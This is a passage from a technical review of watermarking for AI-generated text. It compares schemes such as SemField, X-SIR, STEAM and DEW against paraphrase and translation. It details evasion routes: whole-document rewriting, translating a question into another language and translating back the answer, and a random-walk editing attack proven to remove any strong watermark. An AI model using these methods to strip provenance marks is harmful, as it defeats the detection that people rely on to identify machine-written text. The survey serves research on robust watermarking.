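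*SAMark* reports tests with Mistral-Small-3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote whole passages and was told to avoid the original words and phrases. At a 1% false-positive rate, SAMark's detector found 88% of the book summaries, compared with 58% for PMark and 40% for SemStamp. It found 77% of the web news passages.

When every sentence has to lie in the same part of embedding space, the text becomes repetitive. Without countermeasures, 29% of four-word sequences were repeats, and an AI judge preferred unmarked summaries to marked ones by 59% to 33%. SAMark therefore rejects candidate sentences that resemble earlier ones and rewards new vocabulary. This cut the repeats to 5%, and the judge then slightly preferred the marked text, by 48% to 45%. *SAMark* acknowledges that the filters have no distortion-free guarantee. On web news, the same judge preferred marked texts by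 82% to 5%, yet when it ranked all the schemes' outputs together, it placed SAMark's slightly below the unmarked ones. These two results are unlikely to both be right, so the quality of SAMark's text remains uncertain.

The majority vote causes a more serious problem. Human writers also stick to a subject, and any text whose sentences mostly fall on the same side of the vote will match the majority, whether or not it is marked. Diaa and colleagues found that 5% of human texts had a SAMark score above 7.0, which a true z-score would exceed in about one text in a trillion. With the threshold raised to keep false positives at 1%, the detector found only 46% of unedited marked texts.

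### Smaller units and a fixed set of regions

SwordStamp, the scheme of Diaa and colleagues, makes three changes to SemStamp, and k-SwordStamp makes the same changes to k-SemStamp.

The same regions are valid at every position, so a changed or moved sentence no longer affects its neighbours. In the earlier example, where nearly four fifths of the sentences stayed in their regions, about 16 of 20 would pass instead of 14, and z would be 5.7.

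The software also generates all 64 candidates every time and keeps the one deepest inside a valid region, so a rewording has to shift it further to move it out of that region.

Finally, the unit is a stretch of at most 15 words instead of a sentence. The software splits a longer sentence where the meaning changes most, which it finds by comparing the embeddings of the words on either side of each possible split. If a paraphraser joins two sentences, the detector is likely to split them again near the original place.

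SwordStamp and k-SwordStamp resisted whole-document rewriting much better than SAMark, PMark and SemStamp. At a 5% false-positive rate, the paraphraser DIPPER hid the mark while keeping at least 90% of the content in 6.5% of SwordStamp's documents and 4.5% of k-SwordStamp's. The figures were 19% for SAMark, 27% for PMark and 40% for SemStamp. Sentence-by-sentence paraphrasers succeeded on 5% of SwordStamp's documents and 3% of k-SwordStamp's, about the same as PMark's 3%.

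These gains came with a modest drop in judged quality, from 80.4% to 78.6% for SwordStamp and from 80.6% to 76.2% for k-SwordStamp. PMark had the highest rating, at 86.0%. Of the intermediate steps, adding the fixed regions did the most harm. When Diaa and colleagues added them to a version of SemStamp that already took the deepest candidate, the rating fell from 79.6% to 72.7%, and repeated three-word sequences rose from 9% to 16%. Shorter units and a rule against staying in the same region twice in a row recovered most of the loss. The software draws 64 candidates for every unit, so each sentence took more than 100 candidates.

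Someone who knows how a scheme works may still be able to remove a mark that survives ordinary paraphrasers. In August 2026, Diaa and colleagues ran an adaptive test against SemStamp, k-SemStamp, PMark and SAMark. They removed the marks from 32.6% to 47.9% of documents, depending on the scheme, at a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% content-preservation threshold.

### SemField

All the schemes so far place boundaries somewhere in embedding space, and a sentence near a boundary can change sides after a small edit. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, do without boundaries. The key determines one random direction ω. The detector adds up the embeddings of all the sentences, each scaled to length 1, to get a total A, and computes

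Z = ω·A / |A|

Z measures how far the text as a whole points along ω. If a paraphrase moves every sentence slightly, Z changes only slightly, and reordering the sentences does not change it. Dividing by |A| prevents a repeated sentence from counting as new evidence. To write the mark, the software draws 64 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that raises Z the most.

For any fixed text and a randomly drawn key, Z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however narrow the subject. This gives SemField a firmer basis than SAMark, whose scores depend on how people write. But the guarantee holds only on average over keys, so a company with one key has to check its threshold on human text. In the tests, a 1% false-positive rate required a threshold of about 2.56 instead of the theoretical 2.33.

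Text on some subjects may naturally lean away from ω. The SemField-PL variant therefore uses the first sentence to set whether the rest of the text leans towards ω or away from it, and the detector accepts either direction.

SemField is not distortion-free, because it favours unusual sentences. It picks the candidate closest to the secret direction, and over all possible directions, a candidate unlike the others is picked more often than one that resembles many of them.

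### One test for all the schemes

Comparing figures across these papers is risky. Three of them tested the ordinary green-list scheme on OPT-1.3B with web news and the paraphraser Pegasus, at a 1% false-positive rate. Huo and colleagues detected the watermark in 89% of the texts, Gumma and colleagues in 72%, and Li and colleagues in 1%. Li's figure would mean that a mild paraphraser removed the mark, which contradicts nearly all other tests of that scheme and probably reflects a fault in the set-up.

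Gumma and colleagues ran twelve existing schemes and their own two under one set of conditions, with 500 web news texts and up to 64 candidates per sentence. One of the paraphrasers was a current model, Qwen3.8-27B, with instructions to rewrite the entire document and avoid the original words where possible. These are the detection rates for texts from Qwen3-1.7B at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Scheme | Pegasus (sentence by sentence) | DIPPER (whole text) | Qwen3.8-27B (whole text) | Perplexity before rewriting |
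|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 80% | 45% | 11% | 10.9 |
| SynthID-Text | 59% | 19% | 11% | 9.7 |
| SemStamp | 72% | 31% | 9% | 8.5 |
| k-SemStamp | 38% | 13% | 4% | 7.6 |
| PMark | 81% | 52% | 23% | 4.3 |
| AliMark | 81% | 47% | 37% | 19.0 |
| SAMark | 82% | 70% | 60% | 8.5 |
| SwordStamp | 86% | 65% | 18% | 9.3 |
| k-SwordStamp | 80% | 75% | 56% | 9.0 |
| SemField | 93% | 88% | 71% | 8.6 |
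| SemField-PL | 95% | 86% | 76% | 8.8 |

After sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, the ordinary green list did about as well as most of the meaning-based schemes, and better than SemStamp. Both versions of SemField were already well ahead, but most of the other newer schemes were clearly ahead only after whole-document paraphrase. Against the strongest rewriter, the schemes that ignore sentence order mostly did best, although SwordStamp did much worse than its clustered version. k-SemStamp may have done poorly partly because all the sentence-level schemes here used a general-purpose embedding network instead of one trained for the subject.

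The method of setting the threshold also affected detection rates. When Gumma and colleagues fixed each threshold in advance using 10,000 separate human texts, SAMark's detection rate after the strongest rewriting fell from 60% to 47%, while SemField-PL's rose from 76% to 78%. This fits the finding that SAMark gives some human texts very high scores.

The quality measures in this test are hard to interpret. Human text had a perplexity of about 9.7, and most schemes came close to that. But PMark had a perplexity of 4.3 and SynthID-Text 9.7, although both should match the unmarked model if SynthID-Text ran in its distortion-free setting. Some other difference in how the software produced the texts must account for the gap. MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing, is also hard to interpret. SemField-PL scored 0.66 and no competing scheme exceeded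 0.42, but SynthID-Text and Aaronson's rule scored below 0.02. Those two schemes change the model's output very little, so unmarked text would presumably have scored almost as badly.

SemField also remained detectable when much of the text was missing. After random deletion of 80% of the sentences, the detector still found 79–84% of SemField-PL's documents across three models. Mixing in human writing lowered detection more. When 80% of the sentences came from unrelated human texts, the detector found 21–29% of SemField-PL's documents and 37–53% of plain SemField's.

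All three models in the test had fewer than two billion parameters, and they continued English news articles instead of answering questions. Chatbots usually have fewer plausible continuations to choose from, which should weaken this kind of mark.

### Variety, computing and the strength of the mark

Further experiments with SemField show how much these marks depend on the variety of sentences the model might produce. When Gumma and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes unlikely words more common, detection after the strongest rewriting rose from 66% to 92%. SemField had more varied sentences to choose from, but many of them were bad, and perplexity rose from 6.9 to 34.7.

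The other experiment varied the number of candidates per sentence. Averaged over unedited and rewritten texts, detection was 4% with two candidates, 90% with 64 and 95% with 128. After the strongest rewriting, each doubling added about 14 percentage points. Perplexity hardly changed, so a company can make the watermark more robust with little loss of fluency, but doing so takes much more computing.

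The main practical obstacle is the number of candidates the model must generate for each sentence. In *SAMark*'s measurements, the sentence-level schemes generated between 47 and 65 tokens for every token in the finished text. The delay was much smaller than the token count implies, because the candidates for one sentence all continue the same text and the hardware can produce them in parallel. SAMark took 4.6 seconds per sentence and the green list took 0.9, although the sentence-level schemes ran on faster software. Diaa and colleagues suggest training the model to prefer valid regions by itself, which is possible when the set of regions is fixed and would reduce the number of candidates needed.

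### When the prompt fixes the meaning

Translations, summaries and code leave the model much less choice than open-ended text does. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, sampled 100 good outputs for each of several tasks and measured the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It averaged 0.97 for translations, 0.92 for summaries and 0.59 for open-ended text. By the formula for random planes, two sentences with a cosine of 0.97 fall in the same one of SemStamp's eight regions 78% of the time, compared with 34% for a cosine of 0.59.

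Le and colleagues call this region collapse. If nearly all the good translations lie in one region and the key rules that region out, the software either outputs a bad translation or runs out of attempts and returns an unmarked one. If the key allows the region, the sentence counts as marked, but so would a human's translation. Clusters make the problem worse because they are designed to keep similar sentences together.

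SeqMark magnifies the small differences between candidate outputs. It samples up to 50 likely outputs for the prompt, averages their embeddings and subtracts that average from each candidate's embedding before assigning the candidate to a region. This removes what the candidates have in common, which is mostly their meaning, and lowers the average cosine similarity between translations from 0.97 to 0.01. The candidates then spread over all the regions, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in SemStamp.

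For paragraphs of 8–10 sentences translated from German to English, the detector found every marked text at a 1% false-positive rate, while SemStamp's detector found 30% and the green list's found 11%. COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, was 87.7 with the mark and 87.1 without it. On short programming problems, 33.6% of marked programs passed their tests, compared with 33.8% of unmarked ones. The green-list scheme, at the setting Le and colleagues chose for it, cut the pass rate to 15.0%.

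Single sentences remained difficult to classify. SeqMark detected 77% of marked translations, but 23% of the sentences it flagged were written by humans. If the test used equal numbers of marked and human translations, the detector wrongly flagged about 23% of the human ones. With a single sentence, the detector has only one region to check, and a human's sentence can easily land in a valid region by chance.

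The detector also needs the prompt and the model, and must reproduce the same samples to compute the average. A small network can predict the average from the prompt without the samples, but using it lowered F1 on single sentences from 80% to 71%.

SeqMark avoids the problem of fixed meaning by making the mark depend on wording again. "The train leaves at nine" and "The train departs at nine o'clock" can now fall in different regions, so replacing one with the other can remove the mark. Le and colleagues concede that a strong paraphraser could therefore evade their scheme. In a preliminary test, the paraphrases were often poor translations, but a better paraphraser than those they tried could reword a translation without spoiling it.

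## Watermarks under translation

A paraphrase of "The committee postponed the vote" may keep "committee" or "vote", but the German translation, "Der Ausschuss hat die Abstimmung verschoben", replaces every token. It also moves the main verb to the end, so the words have different neighbours. Translators sometimes join or split sentences too, which disrupts schemes that watermark text sentence by sentence.

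The detector can usually still score the translation, because a multilingual model's vocabulary includes German tokens and the key assigns them colours too. But the model never favoured those tokens, so they are green only at the chance rate. Even a fixed list, which survives paraphrase because many of the model's words remain, fails here because translation leaves little of the original wording except names and numbers. If these make up 5% of the earlier 200-token text, z falls from 4.2 to 0.2.

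A scheme built on an English embedding network may have no meaningful key for German. Schäfer and colleagues tested k-SemStamp with a network trained on English web text. At a nominal 1% false-positive rate, the detector detected 82% of unedited texts, 24% of paraphrased ones and 0.1% of those translated into German.

### Three routes through another language

A text can pass through a second language in three ways:

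- **It stays there.** Someone generates an article in English and publishes it in German.
- **It comes back.** Someone translates the English article into German and then back into English.
- **It starts there.** Someone who wants an English answer translates the question into Chinese, gets a marked Chinese answer and translates that into English.

Back-translation is the mildest of the three, because many of the original words return. *ChainMark* (2026) tested 200-token texts translated into French, German, Russian or Chinese and back. If the round trip changed a share c of the tokens, at least about (1 − c)² of the z-score remained, which matches the earlier calculation for one word of context. Changing 29% of the tokens therefore halves z. SynthID-Text should lose more because it uses four words of context.

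Some watermarks survive translation into another language and back well. *DenMark* (2026) reports about 95% detection at a 1% false-positive rate after back-translation by GPT-4o-mini. Its watermark is designed for diffusion language models, which fill in the tokens of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

The other two cases do not restore the original words. The third case is the most useful for evading detection, since the user ends up with text in the language they wanted. A translator could add its own watermark, but an ordinary translation program would not.

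### Cross-lingual consistency

*Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term cross-lingual consistency for a watermark's ability to keep its strength when text is translated. The paper measures it by correlation and by relative error. The correlation is between texts' scores before and after translation, and it is near 1 if the most strongly marked texts still score highest. The relative error is the average of |S′ − S| / |S|, where S is the score before translation and S′ the score after it. A drop in z-score from 8 to 0.8 is an error of 90%. If none of the watermark survived, the new scores would scatter around zero and the error would be about 100%.

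Baichuan-7B and Llama-2-7B wrote 200-token English texts, which GPT-3.5 then translated into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. The figures below are averages over the four languages, with Baichuan's first.

| Scheme | Correlation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 0.05 and 0.10 | 93% and 90% |
| Distortion-free scheme of Hu and colleagues | 0.14 and 0.19 | 98% and 97% |
| SIR | 0.28 and 0.21 | 90% and 84% |

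SIR, whose key depends on the meaning of the preceding text, did best, but even its mark mostly disappeared. The marks survived no better in French and German than in Chinese and Japanese, though the first two are much closer to English. This makes sense for marks based on exact tokens, since a related word with a different spelling is still a different token.

He and colleagues also tested the third route on English summaries and answers to questions, with Chinese as the starting language. The AUC fell to 0.61 for the green list, 0.54 for the distortion-free scheme and 0.67 for SIR, which makes detection little better than guessing.

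The users would have lost little or no quality. With the green list, the ROUGE-1 score for summaries, which measures overlap with human-written references, rose from 14.2 to 19.0. For answers to questions, it fell slightly, from 19.0 to 18.2. He et al. suspect that Baichuan simply writes better in Chinese than in English. A model equally good in both languages would not produce this gain, but users would still lose little quality as long as the translator was good.

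### X-SIR gives translations the same colour

He and colleagues argue that a green word remains green in translation only if two conditions hold. The translated word must have the same colour as the original under any given list, and the translated context must produce the same list. SIR with a multilingual embedding network is already meant to meet the second condition. X-SIR, the scheme He and colleagues propose, adds the first.

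The software links two tokens in the vocabulary whenever a bilingual dictionary lists them as translations. All tokens linked directly or through other tokens form a cluster. The software then gives one score to each cluster instead of one to each token, so "house", "maison" and "casa" are always the same color, green or red.

Clustering words by shared translation limits which word choices can carry the watermark. If "grey" and "overcast" share a French translation, they fall into one cluster, and the choice between them no longer provides any evidence of the watermark. The watermark has to favour words with different meanings instead, which is more likely to affect the content. A cluster can also include words that are not translations of each other, because the links between words can form chains. For example, "bank" may link to the French word for a riverbank, and through it to "shore".

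X-SIR's AUC was on average 0.22 higher than SIR's in tests that involved Chinese and Japanese. X-SIR helped much less with French and German, because Baichuan's vocabulary covers them poorly. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, breaks rarer words into fragments. Dictionaries list whole words, so these fragments join no cluster.

Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, found this problem in many more languages. They extended X-SIR's dictionaries to 17 languages and translated English texts from the model Aya-23-8B into each of them. At a 1% false-positive rate, X-SIR detected an average of 16% of texts in the five languages with the richest dictionaries, 13% in the middle group and 11% in the group with the poorest. An ordinary green list had a higher detection rate in all 17 languages, even though X-SIR had the higher AUC in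 14 of them, another example of a good AUC accompanying a low detection rate.

Adding a language to X-SIR's dictionary did not reliably improve detection. Mohamed and Gubri compared versions of X-SIR with and without support for a given language in 32 cases, and the AUC was higher without that support in 17. They also found that watermarks survived better in languages with more whole-word tokens. For Hebrew, only 0.13% of the dictionary's words were single tokens.

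The green list's detection rates, between 7% and 29%, are higher than one might expect. Names and numbers that pass through translation unchanged probably account for some of this. Detection averaged about 23% in languages written in Latin script and 15% in the others, where translators have to respell names.

### Detection and quality in four languages

*Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested four schemes in English, Arabic, Chinese and Indonesian. Detection worked well on unedited text for all four schemes in every language. After translation, the AUC fell as low as 0.55 for the green list (Arabic to English) and 0.57 for the fixed list (English to Arabic and Arabic to English). X-SIR held up better, but it was weak after translation from English into Chinese or Arabic. It did better after translation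 into English, which Al Ghanim and colleagues attribute to clusters that group English words more consistently.

They also had GPT-4o-mini compare marked and unmarked texts. The table shows the marked text's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points.

| Scheme | English | Arabic | Chinese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | −11 | −3 | −12 | −24 |
| Fixed list | −16 | −14 | −25 | −32 |
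| X-SIR | −44 | −54 | −54 | −56 |
| Aaronson's rule | −76 | −61 | −62 | −59 |

These figures overstate X-SIR's disadvantage because Al Ghanim and colleagues ran it at δ = 2, twice its designers' setting. X-SIR, like SIR, also lowers red logits, so this setting multiplies the odds of a green word by about 55, compared with 7.4 for the green list. At the designers' setting, Schäfer and colleagues measured −20 for X-SIR and −11 for the green list, a smaller but still clear difference.

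The result for Aaronson's rule is strange, because a scheme that preserves each token's probability on average should lose almost no quality. The software may not have masked repeated contexts, and without that masking a text can get stuck in a loop. Repetition did roughly double in Indonesian and triple in Chinese. But it barely rose in English, where the scheme scored worst, so something else in the set-up was probably wrong too.

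Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest translating a suspect text into English before running the detector. This could work when the original was in English, but not when someone generated the text in Chinese and translated it into English. Whoever runs the detector would have to translate the text back into Chinese, and has no way of knowing that in advance.

### STEAM translates the suspect text back

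Mohamed and Gubri's method, STEAM, leaves the company's watermarking unchanged, so it does not affect the quality of the text. To check a suspect text, the software translates it into up to 20 candidate languages, runs the ordinary detector on each translation, and takes the highest z-score as the final score.

The 20 languages come from a pool of 133. The software picks the first three at random. It then uses data on each language's grammar and sounds to predict which untried languages are likely to give high scores, and updates the prediction after each try. If a translation into Danish scores well, for example, Norwegian becomes a more promising candidate.

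Trying many languages raises the chance of a false alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate, a single test has a z threshold of 2.33. If the software runs 100 independent tests at this threshold, an unmarked text has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of triggering at least one false alarm. To keep the total at 1%, each test needs a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, which raises the threshold to about 3.7. Since z grows with the square root of the text's length, a marked text then has to be about 2.5 times as long to be detected.

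Running 20 independent tests raises the chance of a false alarm to 18%, and bringing it back to 1% requires a threshold of about 3.3. Translations of the same text share names and numbers, so the tests are not fully independent and this correction is slightly too strict. But the software searches for languages with high scores, so its 20 tries can produce more false alarms than 20 random tries. A cautious company would correct for all 133 languages, with a threshold of about 3.8.

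Mohamed and Gubri report detection at a 1% false-positive rate for the highest score, without applying such a correction. This accounts for the repeated tries as long as the unmarked texts went through the same search. With a test set of 500 texts, the threshold depends on about five high-scoring unmarked texts.

They do correct for a different source of false alarms. Tokenizers break some scripts into fragments smaller than a character, and a few of these fragments recur very often. Under Llama 3's tokenizer, a single token made up 21.5% of all tokens in the Tamil texts. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green and this token is green throughout an unmarked text of 200 tokens, the text would have a z-score of about 5.3. If the token were always red, the z-score would be about −1.8. A search for the highest score would keep returning whichever languages had such a bias.

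STEAM therefore replaces γ, the expected share of green tokens, with γ_ℓ, the share measured in 500 human-written texts in language ℓ under the company's key:

z = (G − γ_ℓT) / √(Tγ_ℓ(1 − γ_ℓ))

This removes the average bias of each language, though individual texts can still depart from the average because of their subject.

The table shows detection rates for translated Aya-23 texts at a 1% false-positive rate, for eight of the 17 languages.

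| Language | Green list | X-SIR | Green list with STEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 22% | 15% | 58% |
| German | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| Japanese | 11% | 10% | 50% |
| Korean | 21% | 12% | 46% |
| Hindi | 12% | 6% | 64% |
| Bengali | 7% | 6% | 60% |
| Persian | 20% | 13% | 66% |
| Tamil | 8% | 5% | 50% |

STEAM did much better than either alternative, and about equally well in languages with rich and poor dictionaries. The AUC stayed above 0.94 when the person trying to hide the watermark and the detector used different translation services. A second translation did more damage, and average detection rates fell to between 16% and 40% when the text went from English into another language and then into German, Korean or Bengali. Checking a text costs nothing with Google Translate and $0.06 to $0.22 with the language models that Mohamed and Gubri priced. STEAM is not designed to resist paraphrase,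 so rewording the text before or after translation should weaken it further.

One test casts some doubt on what STEAM detects. Mohamed and Gubri removed the text's original language from the pool of languages. On six languages tested with and without it, detection fell only from 54% to 42%. They conclude that related languages are enough to recover the watermark. But the watermark was in English tokens, and translating a text into Dutch should not restore them.

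The other odd result is that STEAM detected about 80% of the shortest third of the texts but only 33% of the longest third. A watermark should become easier to detect as a text gets longer. The scores may partly reflect some difference between the marked and unmarked texts other than the watermark. Mohamed and Gubri could check this by running unmarked output from the same model through the same translations and the same search.

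### DEW compares the meaning of words and contexts

Schäfer and colleagues' scheme, DEW, takes the opposite approach and builds a mark that should survive translation without any help from the detector. It aims at the same two conditions as X-SIR, but uses embeddings in place of dictionaries and graded scores in place of two colours. It picks each token as follows:

1. The software takes the 32 likeliest candidates and looks up each one's embedding in the language model's own table.
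2. A separate multilingual network computes an embedding of the last three tokens.
3. The software multiplies the token embeddings by one secret random matrix and the context embedding by another. This turns both into arrows in a common space of n = 3,072 dimensions, which it scales to length 1. Call the arrow for a candidate t and the arrow for the context c.
4. It adds λ · tanh(0.5 · √n · t·c) to the candidate's logit and draws the token as usual.

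The product t·c is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Its value is arbitrary, because the two matrices are random and unrelated, but a small change in either embedding changes it only slightly. So if "Haus" lies close to "house" in the model's embedding table, and the German context lies close to the English one, the German word should get nearly the same score.

For unrelated arrows, t·c has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/n, so multiplying by √n gives a standard deviation of 1. The tanh function limits extreme scores, and λ sets the strength. At λ = 2.0, a candidate one standard deviation above the mean gets +0.92 and a candidate one standard deviation below gets −0.92, which multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 6.4. At λ = 2.5, the factor is 10. The detector adds up the scores of the tokens in the text. It needs the key, the token table and the multilingual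 network, but it does not need the prompt or have to run the language model.

A version of DEW that uses only the meaning of the context detected 57% of paraphrased texts but just 4% of German translations. A version that uses only the meaning of the token detected 0.5% of the translations, while the full version at λ = 2.0 detected 44%. This supports He and colleagues' argument that both conditions are necessary. However, the full version detected only 35% of paraphrased texts, fewer than the context-only version. This is probably because the best candidates for the next word often have similar meanings, so DEW gives them similar scores and does less to favor one over another.

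The table compares 200-token texts from Llama-3.2-3B after translation by GPT-4o-mini. The last column again shows wins minus losses against unmarked text, in percentage points.

| Scheme | German, 1% | German, 5% | French, 1% | French, 5% | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEW, λ = 2.0 | 44% | 86% | 24% | 69% | −5 |
| DEW, λ = 2.5 | 52% | 90% | 30% | 75% | −11 |
| X-SIR | 29% | 57% | 21% | 48% | −20 |
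| SIR | 21% | 51% | 18% | 47% | −26 |
| Green list | 3% | 8% | 2% | 7% | −11 |
| SynthID-Text | 2% | 6% | 3% | 7% | 0 |

DEW's quality results are good. At λ = 2.5, the judge rated its texts about the same as the green list's, and their perplexity was slightly lower (9.9 against 10.5). The weaker setting reduced perplexity to 8.9. Generation took 4.8 seconds per text, compared with 3.8 without a watermark.

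The detection rates are much less reliable. Schäfer and colleagues used unmarked English texts to set the thresholds for false-positive rates of 1% and 5%, and they warn that the real rates may differ for German and French. Their other results make it possible to estimate these rates. When they compared marked and unmarked texts after translating both, DEW's AUC at λ = 2.0 was only 0.71 for German and 0.72 for French.

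Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUC of 0.71 and a detection rate of 44% imply that the detector would also flag about 18% of unmarked German translations. At the nominal 5% setting, it would flag about 60%. For French, the estimates are 6% and 37%. The results for λ = 2.5 give almost the same figures. If the company reset the threshold so that the actual false-positive rate was 1%, DEW would detect only about 6–10% of translated texts in either language.

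DEW therefore seems to give German text high scores whether or not it is watermarked. SIR and X-SIR may do the same, which would help explain why X-SIR easily beat the green list here but lost to it in Mohamed and Gubri's test.

Tests on other models fit this explanation. German detection fell to 4% with Gemma-7B's token table and 6% with Falcon-7B's, then rose to 51% and 48% when Schäfer and colleagues substituted Llama's table. They see this substitution as a promising way to transfer the scheme to other models. But detection would also rise if the German tokens in Llama's table simply tended to score high.

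### Languages with little training data

Watermark detection can vary between languages even without translation. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) points out that word structure, script and how software divides text into tokens affect the evidence for a watermark, and that tests in English can hide this. In an experiment reported in *TextSeal* (2026), a version of Aaronson's rule was easiest to detect in Arabic and Chinese and hardest in Japanese, at 51%. *TextSeal* attributes the Japanese result to lower entropy in East Asian scripts, but this does not explain why detection worked so well in Chinese.

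A watermark can work well in a language with little training data if both the model and the detector work in that language. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) reports that its scheme remained effective in several such languages, though it was tested on fewer than 100 texts in each.

False alarm rates vary more across languages. With a fixed list and a threshold of 4, Al Ghanim and colleagues' detector flagged 1% of unmarked texts in English, 3% in Arabic, 5% in Indonesian and 12% in Chinese. The formula predicts 0.003% for every language. With the ordinary green list, the rate was below 1% in all four. X-SIR, at its designers' threshold, flagged 30% of unmarked English texts and 1% of Indonesian ones. A company would therefore have to set a separate threshold for each language, using human-written texts that may be scarce in smaller languages.

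Translation makes these differences matter more, because someone trying to remove a watermark can choose the language in which it survives worst. X-SIR depends on dictionaries and whole-word tokens, which smaller languages lack. DEW depends on embeddings that place a language's words near their English equivalents, and Schäfer and colleagues tested only German and French. STEAM needs only a translation program, and Mohamed and Gubri expect even a poor one to be enough.

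That expectation remains largely untested for the smallest languages. Mohamed and Gubri classify languages by the size of their dictionaries, so their "low-resource" group consists of Bengali, Persian, Vietnamese, Hebrew, Ukrainian and Tamil, which all have millions of speakers and a large presence online. Yoruba and Tigrinya are in STEAM's pool of 133, but Mohamed and Gubri did not translate the marked texts into either language.

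## The argument that every watermark can be removed without loss of quality

Every scheme described so far lost much of its mark to some paraphraser or translator. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, someone with modest computing power can turn any marked answer into an unmarked one of equal quality. The proof doesn't depend on how the watermark works, so it also covers schemes not yet invented.

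### What a strong watermark has to withstand

The proof concerns only strong watermarks, which no adversary with limited computing power can remove without making the text significantly worse. Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks, which resist only specified changes, exist and are useful, for example for keeping AI text out of training data.

The argument assumes a quality function Q(x, y) that scores each answer y to a prompt x from 0 to 1, whoever wrote it. The adversary receives the prompt and a watermarked answer y, and succeeds by producing an answer y′ that the detector does not flag and for which Q(x, y′) ≥ Q(x, y).

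The argument's assumptions favour the watermark's designer. The key is secret, the detector may see the prompt, and the designer may change the model's internals. The adversary can only send prompts to the watermarked model and run weaker models. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) state explicitly in *Watermarking in the Sand* that the adversary has no other model of comparable ability.

### The assumptions

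The proof needs four things to be true.

1. False alarms are rare. For any fixed text, at most a share ε_pos of the possible keys would make the detector flag it.
2. The adversary can judge quality, at least up to the level of the marked model's own answers.
3. Small changes often keep the quality. The adversary has an editing procedure that returns an equally good or better text with probability at least ε_pert, which may be well below one half.
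4. Repeated changes mix. By making small changes and keeping only good texts, the adversary can get from any good answer to any other, and after enough steps the starting point no longer affects where the process ends up.

A watermark that flags human writing is useless, so a designer must keep the false-positive rate low. At a rate of 1%, a typical key marks only about one in a hundred of the good answers. The designer also needs prompts with many good answers, since otherwise the model has no alternatives to choose from. Rejecting the conclusion therefore requires denying that the adversary can judge quality or that repeated small changes can move a text far enough from the original to remove the watermark.

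The case for assuming that the adversary has a judge of quality is that checking a text is usually easier than writing one. A reader can tell a good essay from a poor one without being able to write the good one. The adversary could even ask the watermarked model whether one text is better than another, since, as Edelman and colleagues point out, a yes-or-no reply is too short to carry a watermark.

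### How the conclusion follows

The adversary makes a small random change to the marked text and asks the judge whether the result is at least as good as the original. If it is, the adversary keeps the change, and otherwise undoes it. The adversary repeats this many times and submits the last version. This process is a random walk on the set of good answers.

In a simplified version of the earlier example, a text has 200 words, 130 of them green where chance would give 100, and each step redraws the word at a random position without regard to colour. After t steps, a share (1 − 1/200)^t of the positions is still untouched. After 120 steps that share is 55%, and z has dropped from 4.2 to 2.3, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. After 600 steps z is about 0.2, and after 1,000 only one or two of the original choices remain. If the judge rejects half the changes, removal takes twice as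 many steps.

The general proof works the same way for any mark. The adversary never uses the key or the detector. After enough steps, the probabilities of the possible final texts depend only on the prompt, the editing procedure and the judge, none of which depends on the key. The detector therefore flags the final text with a probability of at most about ε_pos, as it would any other text written without the key. A longer key or a better detector would not help, because a detector that often caught the final text would also often flag unmarked texts. The final text is no worse than the original, because the judge rejected every version that was worse.

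Zhang and colleagues calculate that the attack succeeds with a probability of at least

(1 − v/100)(1 − ε_pos)(1 − ε_dist) · A

Here ε_dist is the remaining influence of the starting text, and A is the probability that enough of the changes pass the judge. More steps lower ε_dist and raise A. The number v allows for texts that start out poor, because the mixing assumption has to hold only from the v-th percentile of quality upwards. If it holds from the median up and the false-positive rate is 10%, the attack succeeds about 45% of the time. The success rate approaches 99% if the assumption holds at every level of quality and the false-positive rate is 1%.

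The theorem is much less definite about how long this takes. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to

1/(1 − g) · log(1/(π_min · ε_dist))

where π_min is the long-run probability of the least likely good answer, and g, a number between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the influence of the start fades. In the simplified example g is 1 − 1/200. With two options per word, π_min is 1/2^200, and for an ε_dist of 1% the expression comes to about 29,000, although roughly a thousand steps are enough. For real text nobody can calculate g, because the calculation would need a table with a row for every possible good answer. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) notes that the result therefore gives no exact condition for when the mark disappears, only that it eventually does.

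### An equally good answer with a different meaning

The adversary in the theorem does not have to preserve the meaning of the text. In a talk on the result, *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, Barak (2023) gives the example of a student who asks ChatGPT for an essay. The student just wants an A, so any other essay that earns an A will do.

Paraphrase and translation are meant to keep a text's meaning, and Zhang and colleagues say that their result would not hold in general under that requirement. If the model is prompted for a story, it can put the mark in the names and appearance of the characters, and it may then be impossible to remove the mark without changing those details. The theorem allows the adversary to change them, along with anything else the prompt left to the model. If the prompt had specified the names, neither the model nor the adversary could have altered them.

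The theorem is therefore compatible with a watermark that survives every faithful paraphrase and translation. A student who just wants an A could replace an example or an argument, which a faithful paraphraser may not do. The better results for sentence-level marks do not contradict the theorem either. For example, the rewriter in the hardest test by Gumma and colleagues could change every sentence but had to keep the document's overall meaning. *SAMark* reports that on one model its detection rate fell by only 5.4 percentage points between a milder and a harsher paraphrase attack, while a competing scheme's fell by 21.8.

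Some people need the meaning to stay intact, such as someone passing on a marked summary of a court judgment, who needs the facts to stay the same. But as with translations, most of the mark then has to be in the wording, which paraphrase can change.

### The attack on three schemes

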